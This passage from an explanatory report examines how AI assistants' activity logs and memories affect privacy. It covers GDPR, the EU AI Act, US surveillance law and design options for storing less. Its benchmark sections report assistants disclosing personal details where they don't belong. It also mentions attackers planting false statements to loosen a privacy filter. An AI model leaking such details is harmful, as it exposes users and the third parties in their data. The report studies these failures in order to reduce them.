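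The attorneys general also cited a promise in Character.AI's privacy policy that the company didn't sell personal information. Constantin (2026) reports in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder disclosed before the auction was a company set up one day before Character.AI picked it, so users had almost no way to judge who might soon own their conversations.

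Under US bankruptcy law, a company whose policy forbids it to transfer personal data can still sell that data if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. The court can approve the sale only after a hearing and the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises the judge on how the sale would affect users. The court must also find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

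Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, urged the court to change the terms of the auction, which was set for 1 December. He complained that Character.AI was offering children's conversations to the highest bidder "without instituting meaningful safeguards", as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026).

An assistant company could offer its users' logs to a buyer in the same way if the logs are on its servers. It couldn't offer files that exist only on a user's own computer, but it could offer any parts of them that the assistant has copied into chats.

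### What European privacy law requires

The GDPR sets four relevant rules for controllers, its term for organisations that decide why and how to use personal data.

- Purpose limitation: the controller must collect data for specified, explicit purposes and may not use it in ways incompatible with them.
- Data minimisation: the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes need.
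- Storage limitation: the controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require.
- Erasure: a person can have data deleted in certain cases, such as when the controller no longer needs it or when the person withdraws the consent on which its use depended.

"Helping the assistant understand you" is a weak purpose for keeping a full log, because anything might be relevant to it. "Checking the account number before each payment" is more specific, and would justify keeping a list of past payees but hardly a record of every page someone opened. Purpose limitation would also make it difficult for a company to collect a log to help the assistant understand users and then use it to target adverts.

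The law doesn't set a maximum time for keeping logs, but a company has to choose a period and be able to justify it. When someone asks the company to erase their data, it must normally respond within a month, or within three if the request is complex.

Despite the right to erasure, a controller may keep data that it needs for legal claims or that EU or member state law requires it to keep. An American judge's order doesn't create an obligation under EU or member state law, so OpenAI would have had to rely on the exception for legal claims, or on some other argument, when it preserved Europeans' deleted chats. The October 2025 agreement avoided the problem by exempting European data from the order, but by then OpenAI had been under the order for more than four months.

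A private log on someone's own computer is probably exempt from the GDPR, which doesn't apply to what an individual does with data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". This household exemption covers keeping a diary or an address book, even though both contain information about other people.

The EU's Court of Justice, however, reads the exemption narrowly. In *Ryneš* (2014), a man had installed a camera to protect his family's house after several attacks. The court ruled that the exemption didn't cover the camera because it also filmed a public street. A log that captures a stream of other people's messages resembles that camera in some ways, though it is closer to a diary as long as its owner keeps it private.

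Logs kept for work are a clearer case. The small firm's log of emails and payments in the supplier example isn't "purely personal", because its owner is running a business, and neither is a therapist's log. The exemption also never covers the company that provides the software or processes the data. If a private user's log goes to OpenAI for summarising, OpenAI isn't exempt even if the user is.

### When AI law requires a log

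The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can find out why if a system causes harm. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise.

This duty doesn't yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as those that assess job or loan applicants. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028.

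Most personal assistants wouldn't be high-risk merely because they can send emails or make payments, but one that ranked job applicants for an employer probably would be. Its log would need to cover things like when it ran, which applications it assessed and what it produced. The act doesn't require a record of the recruiter's typing or browsing.

The act's most detailed list of log contents is also short. It covers systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, and it requires a record of the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who checked the result. Supporters of full action logs therefore can't cite the act as a reason to record everything a user does.

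### Access by police and litigants in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search a home computer, and a judge grants one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to the phones of people under arrest.

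Records held by a company may have less protection. Under the third-party doctrine, people lose much of their constitutional claim to privacy in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976 and to dialled phone numbers in 1979. After these rulings, police could get such records without a warrant, for example with a subpoena, a demand that usually doesn't need a judge's approval in advance.

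The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 12,898 location points, covering 127 days, from a man's phone company without a warrant. The court ruled that the FBI needed a warrant, partly because the records gave such a complete picture of his movements and because nobody can realistically avoid creating them.

An action log could easily be more revealing. On the rough figures given earlier, Computer History would record about 14,000 events in one working day, more than the phone company's total for four months. That supports requiring a warrant. But a prosecutor could reply that people choose to turn on the recording feature, whereas they can't easily live without a phone. *Carpenter* doesn't settle which argument would win.

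The Stored Communications Act of 1986 adds some protection. Police can subpoena a customer's name, payment details and login times from an email or storage company, but they generally need a warrant for the contents of messages. Congress wrote the act long before AI assistants existed, and it is unclear whether a model's summary of a user's activity counts as the contents of a communication.

The act also generally prevents those companies from giving message contents to private litigants. But in a divorce or a dispute with an employer, the other side can demand relevant records directly from the person who has them, including files on that person's own laptop. Storing a log locally mainly ensures that the user knows about a demand and can contest it, whereas a court can order a company not to tell a customer that police have asked for data.

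Confiding in an assistant about a legal problem is also risky because attorney-client privilege, which keeps conversations with a lawyer confidential, may not apply. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that the privilege didn't cover a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case.

A user who expects a lawsuit must also take reasonable steps to preserve relevant logs and other electronic records, and a court can impose penalties if they are lost. A user who had set old summaries to be deleted after a week might have to turn that setting off. But a litigant usually can't make anyone produce a record that never existed.

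### Separating the assistant's record from the person's

Suppose the small firm's assistant pays a fraudulent account in March and the owner discovers the loss in July. To find out where the account number came from, the owner needs a record that goes back at least four months. But storage limitation makes it hard to justify keeping the owner's clicks, typing and messages from other people for that long. If the evidence and this surveillance data are in the same file, someone has to either keep both or delete both.

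The firm could keep the assistant's actions in one file for six months and the owner's in another for a few days. The assistant's file would contain each proposed action, the source of each value, and the owner's instructions and approvals. If the assistant took 20 actions a day, its file would have about one entry for every 700 events in the owner's file.

The approvals have to stay in the longer-lasting file even though the owner made them. Otherwise an investigator couldn't tell whether the owner had approved the payment or the assistant had made it without asking.

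Deletion can still conflict with accountability inside the assistant's record. In the hash chain described earlier, removing a customer's email from the first entry would make the whole chain fail its check. The software can avoid this by keeping the email in a separate file and only its fingerprint in the chain. If the customer asks for erasure, the firm deletes the email and leaves the chain intact. Anyone who still has a genuine copy can calculate its fingerprint and prove that it matches the one in the chain.

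A fingerprint alone may reveal short pieces of information. British bank account numbers have eight digits, so there are only 100 million possibilities. An ordinary computer could calculate the fingerprint of each until it found a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to the content before calculating the fingerprint, store that number with the content, and delete both together.

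Separation works less well when the assistant's record contains personal information. In the Times case, lawyers and judges called the disputed files "output logs", but the files also contained everything users had typed to ChatGPT, and those words caused the privacy dispute. The assistant's record of a fraudulent payment would likewise include the supplier's email and the owner's instructions.

The difference between a log of the user's activity and a log of the assistant's actions shrinks as people delegate more. An assistant that takes 1,000 actions a day could book its user's medical appointments, answer messages from friends and pay a divorce lawyer. A complete record of those actions would reveal much of the user's life, even if the software never logged the user's own clicks.

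## Ways to give an assistant context while recording less

Only one of the four benefits claimed for a full log, help with vague requests, depends on a broad record of the user's life. Predicting permissions mostly requires a record of past decisions, while tracing an account number or investigating a mistake requires a record of what the assistant read and did. Even a vague request usually depends on only one or two facts, such as the name of a repairman a friend mentioned. But nobody knows in advance which facts will be needed, so any smaller record exposes less but also loses some of them.

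### Keeping only the user's decisions

A permission history contains each question the assistant asked, the user's answer and any limits the user set. It leaves out the clicks, typing and messages around each decision. Someone who answered ten questions a day would add 3,650 short entries in a year, about a thousandth of the 3.5 million events that Computer History might record in a working year.

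A history of a user's past permission decisions is enough to predict many later ones. More than half of the improvement that Wu and colleagues got from past decisions came from the first one to four queries. If the entries also name the accounts a user has confirmed, the assistant can use them to flag a supplier's new bank details. But the history doesn't show whom the user means by "whoever I was emailing last week", or which documents the assistant read before it made a mistake.

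Even this small record reveals some private information. If a user refused to share a medical certificate with a travel tool, the entry shows that the certificate exists. The history also records careless approvals in the same way as considered ones.

### Loading only what the current task needs

An assistant could keep nothing about the user between tasks. To pay the usual supplier, it would search the mailbox for old invoices, open the firm's list of payees, make the payment and discard what it had read. The information would stay in the apps that already held it. The assistant could still check where each value came from while it worked, but anyone investigating later would need a separate record of its actions.

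One test of Coco suggests how much an assistant would lose without stored history. Shao and colleagues removed that history from Coco's observer, the part that watches the screen and decides when to offer help, but kept recent screenshots and a short list of rules learned from earlier feedback. The observer's F1 score fell from 0.48 to 0.39 with one model, 0.43 to 0.40 with another and 0.32 to 0.30 with a third. When the researchers trained the model itself instead of giving it written rules, the largest drop was from 0.46 to 0.29.

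So the current screen and a few rules can be enough to time an offer of help reasonably well. They are much less useful when the assistant needs a detail from weeks ago, as the large gains Liu and colleagues found with a phone history show.

An assistant that discards data after a task can still disclose too much during it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 computer-operating assistants in a simulated workspace with six apps. Twelve disclosed information inappropriately in more than half of the scenarios, and several of the assistants best at finishing tasks were among those that leaked most. Countermeasures that needed no retraining cut the leakage rate by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the assistants more useful. The scenarios were harder than ordinary work, so the results are better for ranking assistants than for estimating how often they leak. *CI-Work* similarly found violations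 in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases in simulated office work, and the more useful assistants often committed more of them.

Giving an assistant less personal information should reduce inappropriate disclosures. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), in *CIMemories*, invented ten people with an average of 147 personal details each and asked models to write messages for them, such as a loan application or an email to a landlord. Each model received the person's whole profile every time. After five attempts at every task, GPT-5 had revealed 25% of the details at least once where they didn't belong, and Qwen-3 32B had revealed 69%. GPT-4o revealed only 15%, but it also left out more of what the recipients needed. All three models are now old, and newer ones may well reveal less. The strongest evidence for loading less is that inappropriate disclosures rose as the memory held more details.

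Violations also accumulate with use. If a model reveals a detail in 1% of the tasks where it should withhold it, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it has done so at least once after 40 of them is:

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

Choosing which memories to load is difficult. A common method turns the request and each memory into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then loads the memories whose numbers are close to the request's. If the request is "find a restaurant in Leeds", this method may not load the memory that the user is allergic to nuts, although it matters a great deal.

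*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by giving 18 models questions along with an average of ten memories, some from unrelated parts of the user's life. A model failed a question if any of its three answers used an unrelated memory inappropriately. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3, with a median of 53%. The researchers had searched for questions that cause this failure, so it would be rarer in normal use.

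Setting a strict similarity threshold cut the average rate of inappropriate memory use from 50% to zero. But the models then failed to make full use of a memory they needed on 97% of questions, up from 20%, so the filter had also removed nearly all the useful memories. Having a second model choose the memories worked better. Inappropriate use fell from 50% to 31%, and failures to make full use of a needed memory rose only from 19% to 27%.

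### Separating memories by subject and source

Google's Personal Intelligence lets its Gemini assistant draw on a user's email, photos, searches and YouTube history together. Joshi and Bogen, in *What AI “remembers” about you is privacy’s next frontier*, argue that people need to prepare better for the risks of features like this. CloudTweaks (2026) describes one remedy, which is to store each memory with its source, date and original setting, and to use those details to limit access. An assistant helping with a salary negotiation then couldn't retrieve the user's health information.

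Claude keeps a separate memory for each project, and OpenAI says it keeps what users share through ChatGPT Health separate from their other conversations. CloudTweaks describes these divisions as real progress but too coarse.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, tested a mild version of separation on the *PersistBench* questions. They sorted the memories under headings such as health, employment and finance, but still gave the model all of them. The most successful variant, which let the sorting program add its own headings, reduced inappropriate use of memories by 8.8 percentage points from an average of about 56%. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories. This is a good result for such a simple change, but inappropriate use remained common, and headings don't prevent the model from using any of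 the memories.

A real barrier would keep the other categories from reaching the model. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) proposes checking which audience may receive a memory before the model can access it. Two findings favor this over relying on the model's discretion. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) shows that a memory, such as a pregnancy, can leave traces in an answer that never mentions it, so someone may be able to work out that the model had it. A model's discretion can also get worse. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model that developers had trained further to be helpful might bring up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

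Separating stored information by subject can't prevent every leak. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office in the *CIMemories* test, it included 82% of the financial details the office needed, but also revealed 14% of the financial details it should have withheld. Keeping financial information separate from health information would not have prevented this.

Barriers can also hide information the assistant needs. CloudTweaks contrasts a preference about chocolate with avoiding it because of diabetes. An assistant ordering a cake should know to avoid chocolate, but the bakery doesn't need the diagnosis. The assistant could store "avoids chocolate" as a general preference and keep the reason in the health category. Somebody still has to divide each memory correctly, and Hannoon and colleagues found that sorting worked worst for memories that were ambiguous or belonged in several categories.

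### Summarising and deleting

Another approach is to record everything, extract what seems useful and delete the recording soon afterwards. Computer History works this way, and its summaries help with vague requests as long as the summaries include the right detail.

Shao and colleagues compared Coco's condensed memory with giving a model the full text of long conversations. On a test where the conversations fitted within the model's limits, GPT-5.5 answered 94% of questions correctly with the full text and 82% with Coco's memory. On a test with much longer conversations, it answered 51% correctly without Coco's memory and 68% with it. A year of computer activity would be far too long for a model to read in full, so the model would need some kind of digest even if the original stayed on the disk. Coco's memory is more detailed than a bare summary because it keeps short notes on individual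 moments alongside its general statements.

Storing a summary exposes less than storing the original. Agentic Up's *Your AI agent's memory is a privacy risk* describes research in which keeping only key facts cut by 76% the risk of someone extracting private information. Deleting the source still left recoverable copies 20% of the time, and the article recommends deleting the information everywhere the software has stored or processed it.

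That requires knowing which notes each general statement came from. Coco's memory links each statement to the notes that support it, so software could follow those links when a user deletes a note. It could then remove any statement that had lost all its support and reconsider those that had lost only some.

Facts that must be exact, such as the supplier's account number, shouldn't depend on a summary. A developer could keep a short list of confirmed payees word for word and summarize the rest of the month's activity in a few paragraphs. The list should also record where each number came from.

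### Filtering before anything is stored

Computer History's exclusion list drops whole apps and websites, so it can't separate a dull email from a private one in the same mailbox. Pausing gives finer control, but only while the user remembers that the recorder is running. Two of the five people whose screens Shaikh and colleagues recorded sometimes forgot it was running, and one had stopped worrying about it after a day.

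The General User Model's privacy filter, called the audit module, is designed to make these decisions automatically by applying contextual integrity to each description of the screen.

Shaikh and colleagues illustrate it with a computer science professor who types a banking password into a website. The module first searches the existing user model for related statements. It finds that the professor is careful about sharing passwords, has discussed privacy with students and talks about money only with his spouse. A language model then answers five questions:

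- Is the user disclosing new information? Yes.
- What kind? Banking credentials and account information.
- Whom is it about? The professor.
- Who would receive it? An AI model that builds a picture of the user.
- Should the system pass it on? No.

The module then blocks the description, and the system infers nothing from it.

To test the module, the researchers used the same 18 people and 180 statements as in their accuracy test, and asked participants to skip any statement that violated their privacy preferences. Participants skipped seven statements, or 3.9%. On average, they rated the accuracy of the module's account of what they had shared, and in which settings, at 6.06 out of 7. None of the statements contained a credit card number, phone number or address word for word.

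The seven failures were of different kinds. Two came from a participant who was surprised that the system had named some of their friends. Three came from the person whose system had mistaken a phishing email for a sign of their interests. In that case the filter had let through false information, which a test of privacy expectations isn't designed to catch.

A user model can contain far more than ten statements. If the 3.9% error rate held for a model with 1,000, its owner would object to about 39. The researchers didn't report how many statements participants would have skipped without the module, so it is unclear how much it helped. They also didn't report how much harmless or useful information it blocked.

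The test with screen recordings revealed a more basic problem with using past behaviour to decide what to store. One participant was uncomfortable that the system had stored inferences about sensitive topics. The module had allowed this because the participant had looked at those topics and discussed them with other people, but telling a friend about an illness doesn't mean agreeing to have a computer record it. The participant wanted the filter to be stricter than their past behaviour implied, and wanted to be able to check its decisions.

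The module relies on the user model, so it has the least information when someone first installs it. An attacker might also make it less strict by planting false statements about what the user is happy to share. The filter has to read private material to reject it, so privacy also depends on where it runs.

A filter that is too strict could also make an assistant less safe. A module that blocks banking information would probably drop the supplier's old account number, the detail that would expose the fraud. A filter for an assistant that makes payments would need an exception for confirmed payees.

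### Running the observer on the user's machine

Shaikh and colleagues recommend keeping a user model on the user's own hardware, but the models in their study were too large for an ordinary laptop, so they ran on the researchers' private servers. One participant said they would never have installed the system if they hadn't known and trusted the researcher.

Coco comes closer to this goal because its observer is small enough to run on a single machine. In the week-long study, Coco ran Qwen3.5-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on an RTX 5090, a high-end graphics card. The screenshots, the observer's notes and the memory stayed on participants' devices. The researchers collected only counts of helpful suggestions, unhelpful suggestions and requests for help.

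Shao and colleagues also ran a larger model on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's desktop computer for AI work. The table gives the time from sending the observer a batch of recent activity to receiving its complete answer.

| Machine | Model | Average | 95% of requests finished within |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8 seconds | 7.0 seconds |
| DGX Spark | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 7.5 seconds | 18.7 seconds |

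Both are fast enough for an assistant that offers occasional help. A separate speed test grouped activity into batches of about 15 seconds. At that pace, the DGX Spark would sometimes still be processing one batch when the next arrived.

Much of the speed comes from avoiding repeated work. The software keeps the first and last screenshots in a batch and drops any others that barely differ from the last one it kept. It keeps the clicks and typing from the dropped screenshots, so the observer still receives the full sequence of actions. In the speed test, dropping screenshots this way let the model begin its answer more than 1.7 times as fast. Coco also waits until the user has been inactive for at least a minute before learning from feedback.

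Local processing keeps the constant stream of screenshots away from the provider. But when Coco helps, it passes some of its stored context to a second model, which currently works better in the cloud. That model can also search the memory for more. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that personal information may leave the device at this point. They haven't measured how much energy the observer uses, which would matter on a laptop.

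Local processing does not protect against malware already on the device or against people who have access to it. Its only benefit to the people whose messages are in the log is that fewer companies receive those messages.

### Encrypting the record

With encryption, the system can still record and keep every event, so all four benefits remain, but nobody can read the file without the key. Recall works this way, which protects the data on a stolen laptop and stops a simple program from copying readable files.

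The protection is weaker while the record is unlocked. Malware may be able to take over the app allowed to read it, as Wardle did with ChatGPT's Mac app. A controlling partner may know the PIN or insist that the user unlock it.

Recall can require a face or fingerprint because the person searching is at the computer. But when an assistant pays invoices alone overnight, either the log must stay unlocked or the assistant must work without it. A developer could unlock only a small part, such as the list of confirmed payees, and keep the rest locked until morning.

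The benchmarks described above test models and memories, not locks, so they don't show how well an encrypted log would work with an assistant.

### Letting users write their own preferences

Users can also tell the assistant what they want. The firm's owner could write "never pay a new account until I have confirmed it by phone", which would stop the fraudulent payment without any history. In Yang and colleagues' study of programming assistants, a single statement of what the user permitted cut the share of unauthorised actions that checkers missed from 58% to 9%.

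Shao and colleagues compared giving an assistant a written description of the user with having it learn from the user's behaviour. They simulated four users, whose attitudes to help ranged from wanting to automate everything to preferring to learn by doing. With Qwen3.5-9B, adding a short description raised F1 from 0.19 to 0.39, and Coco's learning raised it to 0.48. The description therefore gave about 70% of the gain from learning, with fewer false alarms (16% against 25%). With the other two models, it gave about 35% and 80% of the gain.

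The description did better than learning (0.32 against 0.21) for one of the simulated users, who disliked frequent notifications and wanted drafts to edit. Perhaps someone who wants few interruptions gives an assistant few chances to learn.

The comparison makes written preferences look better than they would in practice, because the researchers used the same descriptions to generate the simulated users' answers. Real people would leave things out of their descriptions. They also can't describe preferences they haven't formed yet, as Saracay and colleagues found with sweaters.

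The assistant could draft the preferences and let the user correct them. In Coco's normal version, users can see the examples behind each proposed preference, then keep, edit or reject it. A revised preference takes effect only after the user approves it. The General User Model also lets people edit, delete and add statements.

This works only if people are willing to read what the system has written about them. One participant in the study of the General User Model said that a statement wasn't exactly wrong but felt strange in writing. Another would have hidden statements about their abilities even if they were true. Users may therefore delete accurate statements they dislike. They have a right to do so, but the edited profile then describes how they want the assistant to treat them, which doesn't always match what they do. Their wishes may still be the better guide for an assistant that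 acts on their behalf.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) similarly argues that short-term signals from behaviour fail to capture people's real goals and limits. It proposes a personal memory that people can take from one service to another. People wouldn't have to repeat their preferences to every assistant, but each new service that received the memory would be another place it could leak from.

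### Comparing the designs

Developers can combine these designs. For example, encryption and local processing limit who can access a record and would work with any of the other designs. The table covers each design separately. E marks cells based on evidence, often from a small or simulated test of a similar system, and R marks cells based on reasoning.

| Design | Vague requests | Predicting permission | Tracing sources | Investigating mistakes | Main remaining risk |
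|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission history | Little help (R) | Useful, with errors (E) | Only for values the user confirmed (R) | Contains only the user's decisions (R) | Careless approvals (E) |
| Context for the current task | Works if the detail is still in a searchable app (R) | Little help (R) | Works during the task (E) | Needs a separate record (R) | Assistant discloses too much during the task (E) |
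| Separated memories | Relevant memories stay usable (E) | Some help likely (R) | Works if each entry keeps its source (E) | Partial (R) | Details cross between categories (E) |
| Summaries, with the original deleted | Often works, but loses details (E) | Little help (R) | Source often lost (E) | Weak (R) | Copies survive deletion (E) |
| Filtered log | Depends on what the filter drops (R) | Depends on what the filter drops (R) | May lose account numbers (R) | Leaves gaps (R) | Private or false statements get through (E) |
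| Full log processed on the device | Works if a small model is good enough (R) | Same as any full log (R) | Works if the log labels sources (R) | Works (R) | Malware (E); people with the password (R) |
| Encrypted full log | Works while unlocked (R) | Works while unlocked (R) | Works if the log labels sources (R) | Works while unlocked (R) | Attacks through an app that can read it (E) |
| User-written preferences | Covers stated preferences only (R) | Good for stated rules (E) | No help (R) | Identifies the rule in force (R) | Missing or outdated rules (E) |
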